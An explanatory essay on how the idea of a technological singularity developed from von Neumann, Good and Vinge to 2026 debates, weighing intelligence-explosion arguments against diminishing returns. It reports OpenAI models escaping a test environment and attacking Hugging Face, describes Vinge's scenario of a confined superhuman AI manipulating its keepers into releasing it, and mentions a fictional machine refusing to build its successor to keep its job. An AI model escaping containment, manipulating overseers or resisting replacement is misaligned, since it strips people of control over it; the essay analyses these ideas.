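# The meaning of "singularity" since the 1960s: an extension of computing or a break from it

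## What the word means, and four ways to break from established computing

In writing about technology, "singularity" means a future turning point that technical progress is supposed to bring about, in most versions by producing minds more intelligent than human ones. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction defines it as the point at which innovation radically transforms society, especially the point at which artificial intelligence surpasses human intelligence. People who use the word agree on little else. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, predicted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that the human era would end shortly after the creation of superhuman intelligence. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, used the word for something much milder in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025). He describes a singularity that arrives "bit by bit" along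 "one smooth curve", and expects people in the 2030s to still love their families and swim in lakes.

The disagreement came into the open in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician affiliated with the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had developed it over roughly six weeks with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), the organisations behind Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, certified the result the next day, but traditional peer review has yet to catch up and the Clay Mathematics Institute still lists the problem as open. The dispute that followed was about what the word "singularity" requires, not about the proof. Elon Musk wrote, in a post quoted in Mint's *Elon Musk says 'super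 intelligence has arrived'*, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity". Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that there was still no car able to drive itself everywhere, a skill most 17-year-olds learn in about twenty hours of practice, as NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reported. VentureBeat concluded that a threshold had been crossed but that a "post-human Singularity" had not begun.

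### The mathematical and the gravitational sense

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is undefined or stops behaving smoothly. The function 1/x has one at x = 0. Its value is 10 at x = 0.1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001, and it grows without limit as x shrinks toward zero. At zero it has no value, because division by zero is undefined. A function can also have a singularity where its value is finite. The absolute value |x|, which removes a number's minus sign, equals 0 at x = 0, but its graph has a corner there, where the slope jumps from −1 to 1.

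Writers on technology have taken from this the idea of a quantity, such as economic output, that goes to infinity at a particular date. They have also taken the looser idea of a corner in history, a date after which the earlier trend can no longer be extrapolated. A curve that is merely steep has neither property. For example, the function 2^t doubles with every unit of time but has a finite value and a definite slope at every date.

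The physical sense comes from general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, in which a singularity is a breakdown in the structure of space and time. Physicists disagree about how to define it exactly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009), the most widely accepted criterion is a path that ends, so that a particle following it could travel no further after a finite time. A typical black hole, a region whose gravity lets nothing escape, contains a singularity at its centre, which textbooks such as Lumen Learning's *Black Holes* describe as a point of infinite density and zero volume. Many physicists take this prediction as a sign that general relativity fails there.

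The event horizon is a boundary surrounding the centre at some distance. No light or other signal from inside it reaches an observer outside, and whatever crosses it cannot come back.

In the metaphor, the centre of a black hole stands for the failure of existing theory and measurement. Amnon Eden, a computer scientist, used it that way in *The Technological Singularity* (2016), where he argued that IQ scores would become meaningless for minds orders of magnitude more intelligent than ours, much as density does at the centre of a black hole. The horizon stands for a limit on what anyone can see ahead, and also for a point of no return. A writer can mean one without the other. Altman opened his essay with the claim that "we are past the event horizon" and then forecast the 2030s, which makes sense only if he meant that there was no way back. His usage has some support in physics, since a traveller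 who falls into a large enough black hole notices nothing special at the moment of crossing.

Eden held that the technological term comes from black holes, not mathematics. The earliest use recorded in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction supports this view. In January 1983 Vinge compared the coming transition to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". A remark by the mathematician John von Neumann, which a colleague published in 1958, fits Eden's view less well. Von Neumann spoke of an "essential singularity" in human history, a technical term for the most erratic kind of mathematical singularity, near which a function's values approach no limit, not even infinity. He may have meant the phrase loosely, but the word probably reached technology from both sources, and later writers have drawn on whichever suited them.

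### What counts as established computing

Whether any of this would be a break from established computing depends on what established computing is. It starts with the programmable machine, a general-purpose device that carries out any procedure someone can write as instructions, so a new task requires a new program rather than a new machine.

The hardware has improved at a steady rate. Moore's law, named after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip (the tiny switches that do the computing) doubles at a regular interval, usually given as about two years. At that rate, a chip with 1,000 transistors is followed by one with 2,000 after two years, 32,000 after ten and 1,024,000 after twenty. The last two years add 512,000 transistors, as many as the chip had reached after the first 18. The growth looks explosive even though the doubling interval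 stays the same.

*Technological singularity*, a reference article, noted in a 2013 version that Moore's law is a common reason for expecting a singularity fairly soon. Vinge based his own thirty-year forecast largely on steady improvement in hardware. Such arguments use the continuation of an existing trend to predict a break. They also need to explain how better hardware would lead to that break, because doubling the number of transistors does not make a machine twice as intelligent.

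For decades programmers wrote software line by line. Present AI systems come mostly from training. People choose a general form for the program, collect examples and define a measure of error, and the computer adjusts millions or billions of numerical settings until the error falls. Nobody writes the resulting rules, and often nobody can read them, but people still decide what to train and on what data.

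That last condition now looks less secure. *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026), an opinion column in The Business Times, reported an estimate by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast on certain benchmarks as a year earlier. The column attributed the change to the models becoming better at helping Anthropic improve them, rather than to extra computing power. This is a second-hand account of one company's models on selected tests, so it is weak evidence on its own. Altman had already called the use of AI tools in AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" (AI that improves AI), while granting that a system that rewrites its own code with no human involvement would be different.

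### Superintelligence and intelligence amplification

Superintelligence is any mind, artificial or enhanced human, far more capable than the best human minds. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 1997 definition, reprinted in *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* (Danaylov, 2012), requires superiority in "practically every field", including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. He left open whether the mind is conscious and what it runs on, which could be a digital computer or cultured brain tissue. Newspaper definitions tend to be less demanding. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) gives the general definition as AI with intellect beyond human capability, which drops both the breadth and the enhanced humans. Musk's announcement is easier to defend under the newspaper definition. Under Bostrom's, LeCun's point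 about driving is a strong one, because a machine can surpass every mathematician and still fall short in other fields. NDTV noted that there is no universally agreed threshold.

Intelligence amplification is Vinge's name for raising human intelligence instead of building a separate artificial mind. Computers, networks and closer interfaces between people and machines can all do this. Biological methods also count, since the result is still an enhanced human. Vinge counted every improvement in people's access to information as a small gain of this sort, and he guessed in 1993 that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get the top score on any written intelligence test. Enough amplification would produce superintelligence, so the terms eventually overlap. They are also hard to keep apart before that point. Alpöge wrote that he guided Claude through the Riemann proof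 until, in words that Giella quotes, it "began to leave me in awe", and it is not obvious when in that process the machine, rather than the mathematician, became the main contributor.

### Method, pace, foreseeability and kind

A future can depart from established computing in four respects, and an answer about one of them settles nothing about the rest.

One possible break is in the methods used to build the system. A larger trained model on faster chips plainly continues present methods, while Vinge's suggestion of connecting the brains of animal embryos to simulated neural structures as they develop plainly does not. Machines that design their own successors are harder to classify, because they might use the same chips and training procedures that people use now. The technique would then continue while the designer changed, so anyone who claims or denies a break in method should say whether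 they mean the technique or the designer.

A break in pace occurs when progress leaves its earlier curve. In the transistor example, the jump from 512,000 to 1,024,000 is not a break, but a doubling in six months or a stall would be. Identifying a break requires a quantity and a past record of it, and one quantity can show a break in the same year that another does not. The METR estimate concerns pace. If it holds up, one company's progress on some tests has accelerated beyond its earlier trend. A feeling of speed is much weaker evidence because, as Altman remarked, an exponential curve always looks vertical ahead and flat behind.

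Foreseeability concerns what people can know beforehand, and a smooth curve does not guarantee it. Someone in 1980 could have extended Moore's law by thirty years and come near the right number of transistors without any idea of what people would do with them. Altman describes a smooth curve, yet he found it hard even to imagine what people will have discovered by 2035. Ordinary inventions have always caused surprises like these, so a break in foreseeability has to mean that people can no longer use present knowledge to predict even the broad outline of events.

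The last question is one of kind, whether what follows is still human life with better tools. It might not be, either because the tools pursue ends of their own or because people stop being human in the present sense. The first possibility came up in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Altman had said in an interview that "we are now, like, in the singularity", but Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, disagreed that month, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*. Jackson said the models were still trying to complete a task that humans had assigned, and had neither set their own goals nor shown that they could sustain themselves. VentureBeat reached its verdict in November for a similar reason, that human researchers still chose the problems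 and supplied the first strategies.

An invented case shows how the answers can differ. A hospital buys a diagnostic program that engineers trained with the usual methods and chips. Its accuracy has risen this year by the same amount as in each of the last ten, so there is no break in method or pace. But it detects illnesses from signs that no doctor recognises, and doctors can no longer use medical knowledge to predict, even roughly, what it will find next. Within medicine, that is a break in foreseeability. Patients get treatment sooner but otherwise live as they did before, so there is no break in kind. If the hospital later offered an implant that let patients merge their memories with one another, built with the same techniques and improving at the same steady rate, there would be a break in kind but still none in method or pace.

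The texts that gave the word its technological meanings appeared over almost half a century. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam published von Neumann's remark in a tribute in 1958. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" without using the word "singularity". Vinge applied the word to machines smarter than people in a short magazine piece in 1983 and developed the idea in his 1993 essay. The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized it in 2005 with his book *The Singularity Is Near*.

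## Von Neumann's accelerating history and Good's ultraintelligent machine

The remark that Ulam reported is about history as a whole, while Good's paper is about machines and is the only one of the two to offer an argument. Later writers conflated them. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* credits Good with the concept in its title. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) tried to separate the two ideas again in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warning that an intelligence explosion is a different thesis from a general acceleration of technology or the economy.

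### One sentence about history

Ulam (1958) had known von Neumann for 25 years when von Neumann died in 1957. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, he recalled a conversation with him about "the ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in the way people live. Ulam wrote that this acceleration "gives the appearance of approaching some essential singularity" in human history, after which people's affairs could no longer go on in their familiar form.

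Ulam gives no date for the conversation and does not say who chose the phrase. He puts quotation marks around the remark of von Neumann's that comes just before, a worry that people might one day lose interest in abstract science. The sentence about the singularity has none, so it is probably a paraphrase. In a letter of December 1957 to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) described his first draft of the tribute as "written in haste" and still uncorrected, though he expected to have time for changes. The idea may well be von Neumann's, but the sentence is not reliable evidence of his exact words.

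The sentence does not refer to intelligent machines. Von Neumann's work could have led him to that idea, since he spent his last years on a mathematical theory of automata and the workings of the nervous system. But Ulam describes that work elsewhere in the tribute and does not connect it with the singularity. The remark appears among reflections on how human interests and values might change.

Von Neumann's own 1955 essay in Fortune, *Can We Survive Technology?*, fits this broad reading. He argued that the industrial revolution had kept accelerating safely because it always had more territory to spread into, and that by the mid-twentieth century it was running out of room. This limited safety, not technical progress itself. In a passage reproduced on organism.earth, he called progress in control and communication "explosive", the closest the essay's excerpts come to Good's vocabulary. The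 crisis he described was political and geographical, arising from powerful technologies on a planet of fixed size. Vinge later read the remark in Ulam's tribute the same way, as about "normal progress" rather than superhuman minds.

Ulam's tribute says that von Neumann's enormous knowledge of history shaped his forecasts through "a sort of analytic continuation". In mathematics, analytic continuation extends a function from a region where its values are known into a larger region, and it cannot pass through an essential singularity. If the two metaphors are read together, von Neumann was saying that his own way of forecasting, which carried the past forward, would stop working at some point. Ulam does not draw this inference, and the metaphors appear a page apart. He reports that von Neumann's guesses about the political events before the Second World War and the military events during it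 were mostly right, but that von Neumann wrongly expected another calamity almost immediately afterwards.

### Good's argument, step by step

Good came to his argument through computers. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) opens with Alan Turing's article on whether a computer could think. Turing had gone further than that article in 1951, when he said that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", as quoted by Muehlhauser (2012) in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas. He did not say there that machines would design their successors, but Good (1959) made that claim in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a paper based on a lecture at IBM in December 1958. Good supposed that a good enough machine might cost $100 million and could then design a better one, at which point "an 'explosion' will clearly occur".

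The fuller version, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), grew out of talks in October 1962 and January 1963. It begins by defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Like Bostrom's later definition of superintelligence, this requires breadth, and a machine that merely equals the best people at everything does not meet it.

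The next premise is that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the definition already covers it. Few people would dispute that, but the premise leaves out the materials, factories and experiments that making a better machine also requires. An advantage in thinking does not automatically bring an advantage in those.

Good then infers that the machine could design machines better than itself. His premises show only that it would be a better designer than any human. He also needs the unstated assumption that the first ultraintelligent machine is not already close to the best machine possible. With that assumption, the inference is reasonable, because if people could build the first machine, a far better designer should be able to improve on it. This holds even if people built it by trial and error without understanding how it works, because the machine would be better at trial and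 error too.

Good mentions a science-fiction story in which a machine that could design a better one refuses, for fear of losing its job. He did not think such a refusal would be a great obstacle, since the machine could gradually improve itself beyond recognition by acquiring new equipment.

Good writes that once machines can design better machines, there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that leaves human intelligence far behind. He gives no rate of growth or length of time, and he does not say why each improvement should make the next one easier. He comes closest to giving a reason in his answer to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of merely ordinary intelligence would be uneconomical,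 but he thought it "fairly probable" that at double the cost the machine would be ultraintelligent.

Good's argument depends on that guess, which assumes very high returns on investment in intelligence. Twice the money would produce a mind far beyond any human genius instead of an ordinary one. He made a related assumption in 1959, when he wrote that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a "critical size", and that the period between having no very good machine and having many would therefore be short. He offers no evidence about the returns in either paper.

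Good concludes that people would not need to invent anything after the first ultraintelligent machine, but only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". On his account, the intelligence explosion happens whether or not the machine is docile, and only the benefit to people depends on its docility. This is a strange safeguard because it relies on the machine for the instructions. In 1959 he had instead described the requirement as giving machines the aim of serving human beings.

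People who quote the passage often leave out the condition. Yudkowsky, History of Information and Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a recent restatement of the same feedback loop, all end the quotation just before it. Good is partly responsible, since he left it out of his own conclusions, where he says simply that an ultraintelligent machine is more likely than not to appear within the twentieth century and be the last invention people need to make.

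Good was less confident about the outcome than his conclusions suggest. An economist named Carter had estimated John Maynard Keynes's value to the world at 100,000 million pounds or more. Good proposed that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a "megakeynes", a million times as much, but he was uncertain whether the value would be positive or negative. He thought the human race might survive indefinitely or become redundant. Even so, he opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

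### What the machine would be made of

Good promised no blueprint for the first ultraintelligent machine, but he thought it would probably contain a vast artificial neural network, made of simple units whose connections grow stronger or weaker with experience. He based its organisation on the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory that a thought corresponds to a group of brain cells firing together. An instructor would teach the machine much as one teaches a child, with positive and negative reinforcement. The machine would need ordinary language so that the instructor could teach it quickly and later learn from it quickly.

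He proposed a learning rule in which each artificial connection would have a fixed set of possible strengths. A connection's strength would have a small chance of rising one step when the connection contributed to a successful result, and a small chance of falling when it had been idle for some time. The chances had to be small because the strengths would otherwise change too fast for the machine to be useful.

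Good based his case for a network on a calculation about speed. He expected large computers to reach a billion pulses per second by about 1980, which would make them perhaps a million times faster than the brain at single operations. But the human cortex has about five billion nerve cells, each with thousands of connections, and many of them work at once. He therefore concluded that the machine would have to be "ultraparallel", with millions of units operating simultaneously. He suggested connecting them with tiny short-range radio transmitters and receivers, whose tuning accuracy would represent the strength of each connection. He was not certain that this much parallelism was necessary, because brain cells are unreliable and a machine made of reliable parts might need far fewer operations.

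An ordinary electronic computer would work alongside the network and handle whatever could be reduced to formal rules. Until such a machine existed, Good expected the best intellectual work to come from people and computers working very closely together. He thought that successes of this kind by 1980 would attract the money for the next stage. In this plan, intelligence amplification is a step towards a separate artificial mind.

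All of this places the first ultraintelligent machine within computing as Good knew it, or at least within its research programme. The radio links look odd now, though the trained network does not. But Good wrote that later machines "will all be designed by ultraintelligent machines", and he declined to guess what principles they would use.

### From "better" to "explosion"

Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine scores 1 on some scale of intelligence, and each machine designs a successor 10% better than itself. The score is 2.59 after ten generations, 10.8 after 25, and over 1,000 after 73, and it keeps growing without limit. Now suppose instead that the gains are 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, each half the one before. The scores are then 1.10, 1.155, 1.184 and 1.199, and level off near 1.21. Every machine in this second series still designs a better one, as Good said it could, but there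 is no intelligence explosion.

Each machine can therefore be better than the last without causing an explosion, depending on the ratio of each gain to the one before it. Every series in the table starts with a 10% gain, and only this ratio varies.

| Each gain as a share of the previous gain | Score after 10 generations | Eventual ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.59 | none |
| 99% | 2.49 | about 17,000 |
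| 90% | 1.88 | 2.65 |
| 50% | 1.21 | 1.21 |

In the second row, the gains shrink and the series levels off, but only at about 17,000 times the starting score. A sceptic can therefore use diminishing returns to rule out an enormous increase only if they set in fast enough. A series can also grow without limit but too slowly for anyone to call it explosive. If each generation's gain is 10% divided by the generation's number (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), the score grows forever but takes more than 600 generations to double.

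The time each generation takes also matters. Seventy-three generations take a lifetime at one a year, but about ten weeks at one a day. A post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) illustrates this with a savings account that pays 1% interest. The balance grows exponentially but takes about 70 years to double, so its owner never experiences a "wealth explosion".

Yudkowsky uses a nuclear chain reaction to separate the question of whether a process can sustain its own growth from the question of how fast it grows. In a pile of uranium, each neutron that splits an atom releases others, and k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. In the first human-made chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. The doubling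 was that slow only because 0.6% of the neutrons arrived late, from the decay of fission products. Had k been 1.0006 without counting the late neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Depending on the time between generations, the same return per generation can therefore produce growth that is slow enough for people to supervise or too fast for them to do so.

Yudkowsky uses k as shorthand for the return on using intelligence to improve intelligence, without claiming that minds behave like uranium. In the case he calls a "fizzle", an effort of size w brings a return of only log(w). An effort of 1,000 units returns 6.908 units, and reinvesting those raises the return only to 6.915. If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy. If k is well above 1 and generations are short, a single system could improve explosively. Good considered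 only this last case. Yudkowsky thinks it is the most likely, but treats the size of the returns as an open problem.

In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers supplied the missing premise, which he called the proportionality thesis. In his version of the argument, people build machines with human-level intelligence, those machines lead to somewhat more intelligent ones, and repeating this step leads to superintelligence unless something intervenes, such as a catastrophe or a deliberate decision to stop. The repetition depends on the proportionality thesis, which corresponds to the top row of the table. In the 2012 wording that Yudkowsky quotes, an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

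The obvious objection to the thesis is that it assumes what Good needed to prove. Chalmers replied that small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in results. Turing was not many times more intelligent than the average person, but he helped to produce the computer, and the average person produced nothing comparable. If so, a 10% gain in one generation might lead to a gain of more than 10% in the next. The example is suggestive but hard to generalise from, because it concerns one person who worked when a great discovery was within reach, and someone equally gifted a century later would find that discovery already made.

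### Whether improvements get harder

The economist Robin Hanson raised an objection close to that last point in 1998, in comments on Vinge's essay. He said that anyone sensible makes the easiest improvements first, whereas people who expect an explosion often imagine an engineer who makes itself 1% smarter and then finds the next 1% just as hard. Schools teach the most valuable ideas first, and further years of schooling eventually add less. Factory workers improve quickly and then more slowly. Average IQ scores rose a great deal over the twentieth century, but the rise was steady and did not accelerate. For decades, engineers used better computers and communications to design better chips, which is about as close to Good's loop as history had come. But their tasks became harder as they became more capable, and Moore's law did not speed up.

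The best reply is Yudkowsky's. The brain stayed the same in all of those cases. People have reinvested the proceeds of farming, science and computing in many things, but never in larger brains, faster nerve cells or better low-level wiring, and an AI could reinvest in the equivalents of all of these. Evidence about students and factory workers therefore measures the returns to a mind that cannot rebuild itself. Yudkowsky cites human evolution as positive evidence, since getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He himself calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". It concerns a single line of descent, and changes that evolved easily may still be hard to engineer. The reply weakens Hanson's analogies, but it does not show that the returns are high.

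In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad supports the objection with figures. He compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it, where the fish near the surface go first and each later catch takes longer. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of 18, and Moore's law continued only because companies put far more labour and money into it.

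Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come near the human level. He disputes the claim that intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate through several orders of magnitude. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years, and even doubling every two years would take twenty. He considers the claim of still faster growth extraordinary, meaning that it has a low probability before we look at the evidence, and he argues that its defenders need correspondingly strong evidence.

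Thorstad's semiconductor example can also support the other side, because it shows that progress can stay steady while research productivity falls steeply, as long as research effort grows fast enough. Human effort cannot grow like that for long, which is why he calls the situation unsustainable. But if machines do the research, better machines mean more and better researchers, so the effort grows along with the results. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues from empirical evidence that such a loop could overcome diminishing returns if AI takes over AI research. This is a serious reply, but it is incomplete because chip companies increased both labour and capital, and an artificial researcher directly replaces only the labour. If progress depends mainly on large experiments or new factories, adding researchers will help less than the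 argument suggests.

Thorstad's demand for evidence is strongest against those who predict a thousandfold increase within months. Good named no rate, and his conclusion that human intelligence would be "left far behind" needs fewer generations of high returns. But he also wrote "unquestionably", and neither side has produced evidence that justifies the word.

### Getting past the human level

In the same exchange of 1998, the philosopher Max More doubted an earlier step in the argument, that a machine as intelligent as a person would quickly produce something more intelligent. He pointed out that we already have a great many human-level minds, some of them studying the mind, and they have not made themselves smarter. A machine could think faster, but More argued that speed would not make much difference without better ideas about intelligence, because a community of people can get the same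 benefit by dividing up the work, and even a fast thinker has to wait for experiments to finish.

This objection does not affect Good's formal argument, which begins with a machine already far more intelligent than we are. And More agreed that once superintelligence exists, the next improvement should come more easily. But the objection does count against Good's unsupported guess that doubling the cost would turn an ordinary mind into an ultraintelligent one. Anyone who argues that an intelligence explosion could start from human-level AI has to explain why a machine at our level would succeed where we have not.

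Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon gave the best explanation in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, a 2012 survey that Yudkowsky recommends. They based their case on the advantages a mind in software would have over a brain. Such a mind can move to a larger or faster computer and make as many copies of itself as the available machines will run. Each copy has the full skills of the original, whereas a new human expert takes decades to raise and train. The mind can also change its own code, while brain scientists cannot rewrite their own brains. These advantages would exist as soon as someone built the first human-level system, even if chips never improved again. Muehlhauser and Salamon did not assume that Moore's law continues, that better hardware brings better software at the same rate, or that progress in AI was accelerating.

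This answers More's comparison, since human researchers have never had those options, but the explosion would still depend partly on hardware. If chips stop improving, the number of copies depends on how many computers already exist and how much computing each copy needs. If the first system fills a whole data centre, there may be few copies for some time. A system with access to its own code also might not know what to change. A network that learned its abilities through reinforcement, as Good expected, might be able to read all its connection strengths and still not know which ones to alter. Copying would at least make it easier to try changes and discard the failures, so the result again depends on how many trials an improvement takes.

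### The four breaks in the two accounts

Ulam mentions no method in his report of von Neumann's remark, so we cannot judge whether its method extends computing or breaks from it. In Good's account, people would design the first ultraintelligent machine with neural networks and electronic computers, an extension of established computing. The break comes one generation later, when machines take over the designing. Good deliberately left open whether the technique would also change then.

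It is less clear whether the pace of progress breaks with the past. Von Neumann described progress as already "ever accelerating", so further acceleration would continue the old pattern, and only the singularity at its end would depart from it. Good does claim a break, since his explosion begins with a particular machine and departs from the earlier course of progress. His premises do not establish this break, because they are equally true of machines whose improvements taper off near 1.21.

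Neither von Neumann nor Good claims outright that the future cannot be predicted. One can read that claim into von Neumann's remark through the idea of analytic continuation, but Ulam says only that human affairs could not continue as they are, and people can foresee an ending. Good expected society to change "in an unimaginable way" and could not guess the principles of later machines, but he still discussed the main outcomes, from indefinite survival to redundancy. He could therefore foresee the broad possibilities, though not the details, which falls short of a break in foreseeability.

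In his remark, von Neumann asserts only a break in kind with any clarity, and he gives neither a cause nor a description of it. Ulam also hedged the claim by writing that progress "gives the appearance" of heading toward such a break. For Good, whether the break happens depends on whether the machine is docile, a condition that people who quote him leave out. If it is docile, people go on living as humans, with better tools and no further need to invent anything. Otherwise, the machines pursue their own ends and the break in kind is complete.

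## Vinge's singularity: superhuman intelligence and the limit of prediction

Vernor Vinge gave von Neumann's unexplained turning point a cause, the creation of minds more intelligent than ours, and added that nobody can foresee what comes after it. In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he recalled realising on a scientific panel in 1982 that things would become very different soon after anyone built a machine as intelligent as a person. He said the results would be in some sense unknowable because "the creative impetus would not be from us".

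Vinge's column of about 900 words in the magazine *Omni* followed in January 1983. He lists it in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". In the column, he wrote that the world would pass "far beyond our understanding". As a fiction writer, he saw this as a problem for authors, who needed a nuclear war in between if they set a story more than a century ahead and wanted the story's world to be intelligible. Vinge developed the argument in a paper for a March 1993 symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute.

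### Four routes and one trend

*Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, the symposium text of Vinge (1993), lists four ways in which science might produce greater-than-human intelligence. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network, together with its users, might do the same. People might become so closely connected to computers that they count as superhuman. Biologists might also find ways to improve the human brain.

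Vinge took the number of routes to superhuman intelligence as a further reason for confidence. But the first three depend largely on better hardware, so they are likely to fail together, which lowers the chance that at least one route succeeds. Suppose, for illustration, that each route had a 30% chance of success. If all four were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 76%. If the three hardware routes always succeeded or failed together, it would be 51%.

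To get a date from the hardware trend, Vinge had to know how far computers were from the brain, and experts disagreed widely. At a workshop that Thinking Machines Corporation held in August 1992, the majority expected hardware to match the brain's computing power in ten to forty years. One minority put the largest computers within a factor of 1,000 of the brain, a gap that would take at most 20 years to close if computing power doubled every two years. Another minority suspected that single nerve cells compute far more than most people believe, in which case the gap might be a factor of ten billion and take 66 years to close at the same rate.

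Vinge thought that if the second minority was right, engineers would be unable to automate the design work that further hardware improvement required. The hardware curve would then begin to flatten early in the 2000s, rather than just reach the required level later. So on his own account, the trend continues only if machines take over some of the thinking, which is part of what he used the trend to predict.

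Powerful hardware might not be enough for a machine to reach human-level intelligence. In replies to critics in 1998, Vinge imagined analysts in 2050 explaining why no machine had ever done so, and he invented a law for them. Under this law, the most that software can achieve grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. If the hardware improves from 1,000 units to 1,000,000, the ceiling on the software doubles, because the logarithm goes from 3 to 6. Vinge did not claim that the law was true, and he admitted that he had no measure of a program's effectiveness. But his 1993 forecast gives little reason to reject the law, because it did not include a trend for software comparable to the one for hardware.

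### What von Neumann and Good left out

Vinge read von Neumann as having only "normal progress" in mind. For Vinge, superhumanity was "the essence of the Singularity", and without it people would get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed. If human researchers developed cheap fusion power and a cure for ageing in the same decade, human affairs might change enough to count as von Neumann's singularity, but not as Vinge's. The two differed over the cause, but Vinge said in 2001 that both expected the situation to become unknowable.

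Vinge used superhuman intelligence to explain why progress would speed up. Animals can adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection works. People can try things out in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that machines running such simulations at still higher speeds would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and other animals, and would also speed up the creation of even more intelligent minds.

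Several critics doubted this. In 1998, Hanson collected comments from 13 people in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Vinge replied, and the debate then moved to an email list for two weeks. There, Hanson interpreted the argument from simulation as a claim that progress speeds up as the processors involved get faster. He objected that progress had accelerated greatly over a hundred thousand years while the brain's speed stayed the same, and that computers had become vastly faster over the last century without much increase in economic growth.

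In a defence posted to the list, Hal Finney suggested that computers might still make up too small a share of the world's total thinking power to have a visible effect (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). This is a reasonable answer to the second problem, but Hanson pointed out that even if computing power came to dominate the economy and kept growing at its existing rate, output would double about every two years. He was not sure that this was fast enough for the scenario Vinge described.

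Vinge disagreed with Good about control. He granted that Good had captured the essence of the runaway, but thought Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. An ultraintelligent machine, Vinge argued, would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. He quoted Good's passage with its condition that the machine be docile, so he had seen the condition and rejected it. The complaint is a little unfair to Good, who had considered that people might become redundant. Vinge himself recorded Good's proposed rule for such a world, that each being should treat its inferiors as it would like its superiors to treat it. He called the idea wonderful and added that most of his friends did not believe it.

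To show that nobody could keep such a machine confined, Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked at home by masters who think a million times more slowly. Given a few years, he argued, the prisoner would surely find some "helpful advice" that incidentally led to its release. At that ratio, a year for the prisoner is about 32 seconds for the masters. But if a master takes one minute to read and answer a message, the prisoner waits almost two years for the reply. It can plan at length, but in a few years it can test its ideas about the masters only once or twice. The example makes escape plausible over months of outside time, but not as quick or as certain as Vinge suggested.

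Vinge also rejected building rules into the machine's mind. He argued that any rules strict enough to work would make the machine less able than an unrestricted rival, and that competition would favour the rival. This argument depends on builders racing each other, and it is weaker if one builder is far enough ahead to keep its lead with a less able machine.

### The dog that thinks fast

Vinge used the term "weakly superhuman" for a mind that, like the prisoner in the locked house, thinks faster than its masters but not better. Strong superhumanity would be more than a human-equivalent mind running faster, because speed alone does not give a mind ideas that its structure cannot produce. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would arrive at any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. He clearly expected the answer to be no, but added that we might see something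 different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up.

The example is persuasive partly because dogs cannot write down a result and build on it later. People can, and a thousand years of accumulated human work has produced a great deal that no one could have thought of in a single lifetime. A fast human mind might therefore achieve far more than the fast dog example suggests, even though it would still be only weakly superhuman. Vinge made the same distinction in 1998 when discussing uploads, which are human minds copied into computers. If the copies merely ran faster, he wrote in a post to the list, they "would not become much greater within themselves", although people outside would still see a form of superhumanity.

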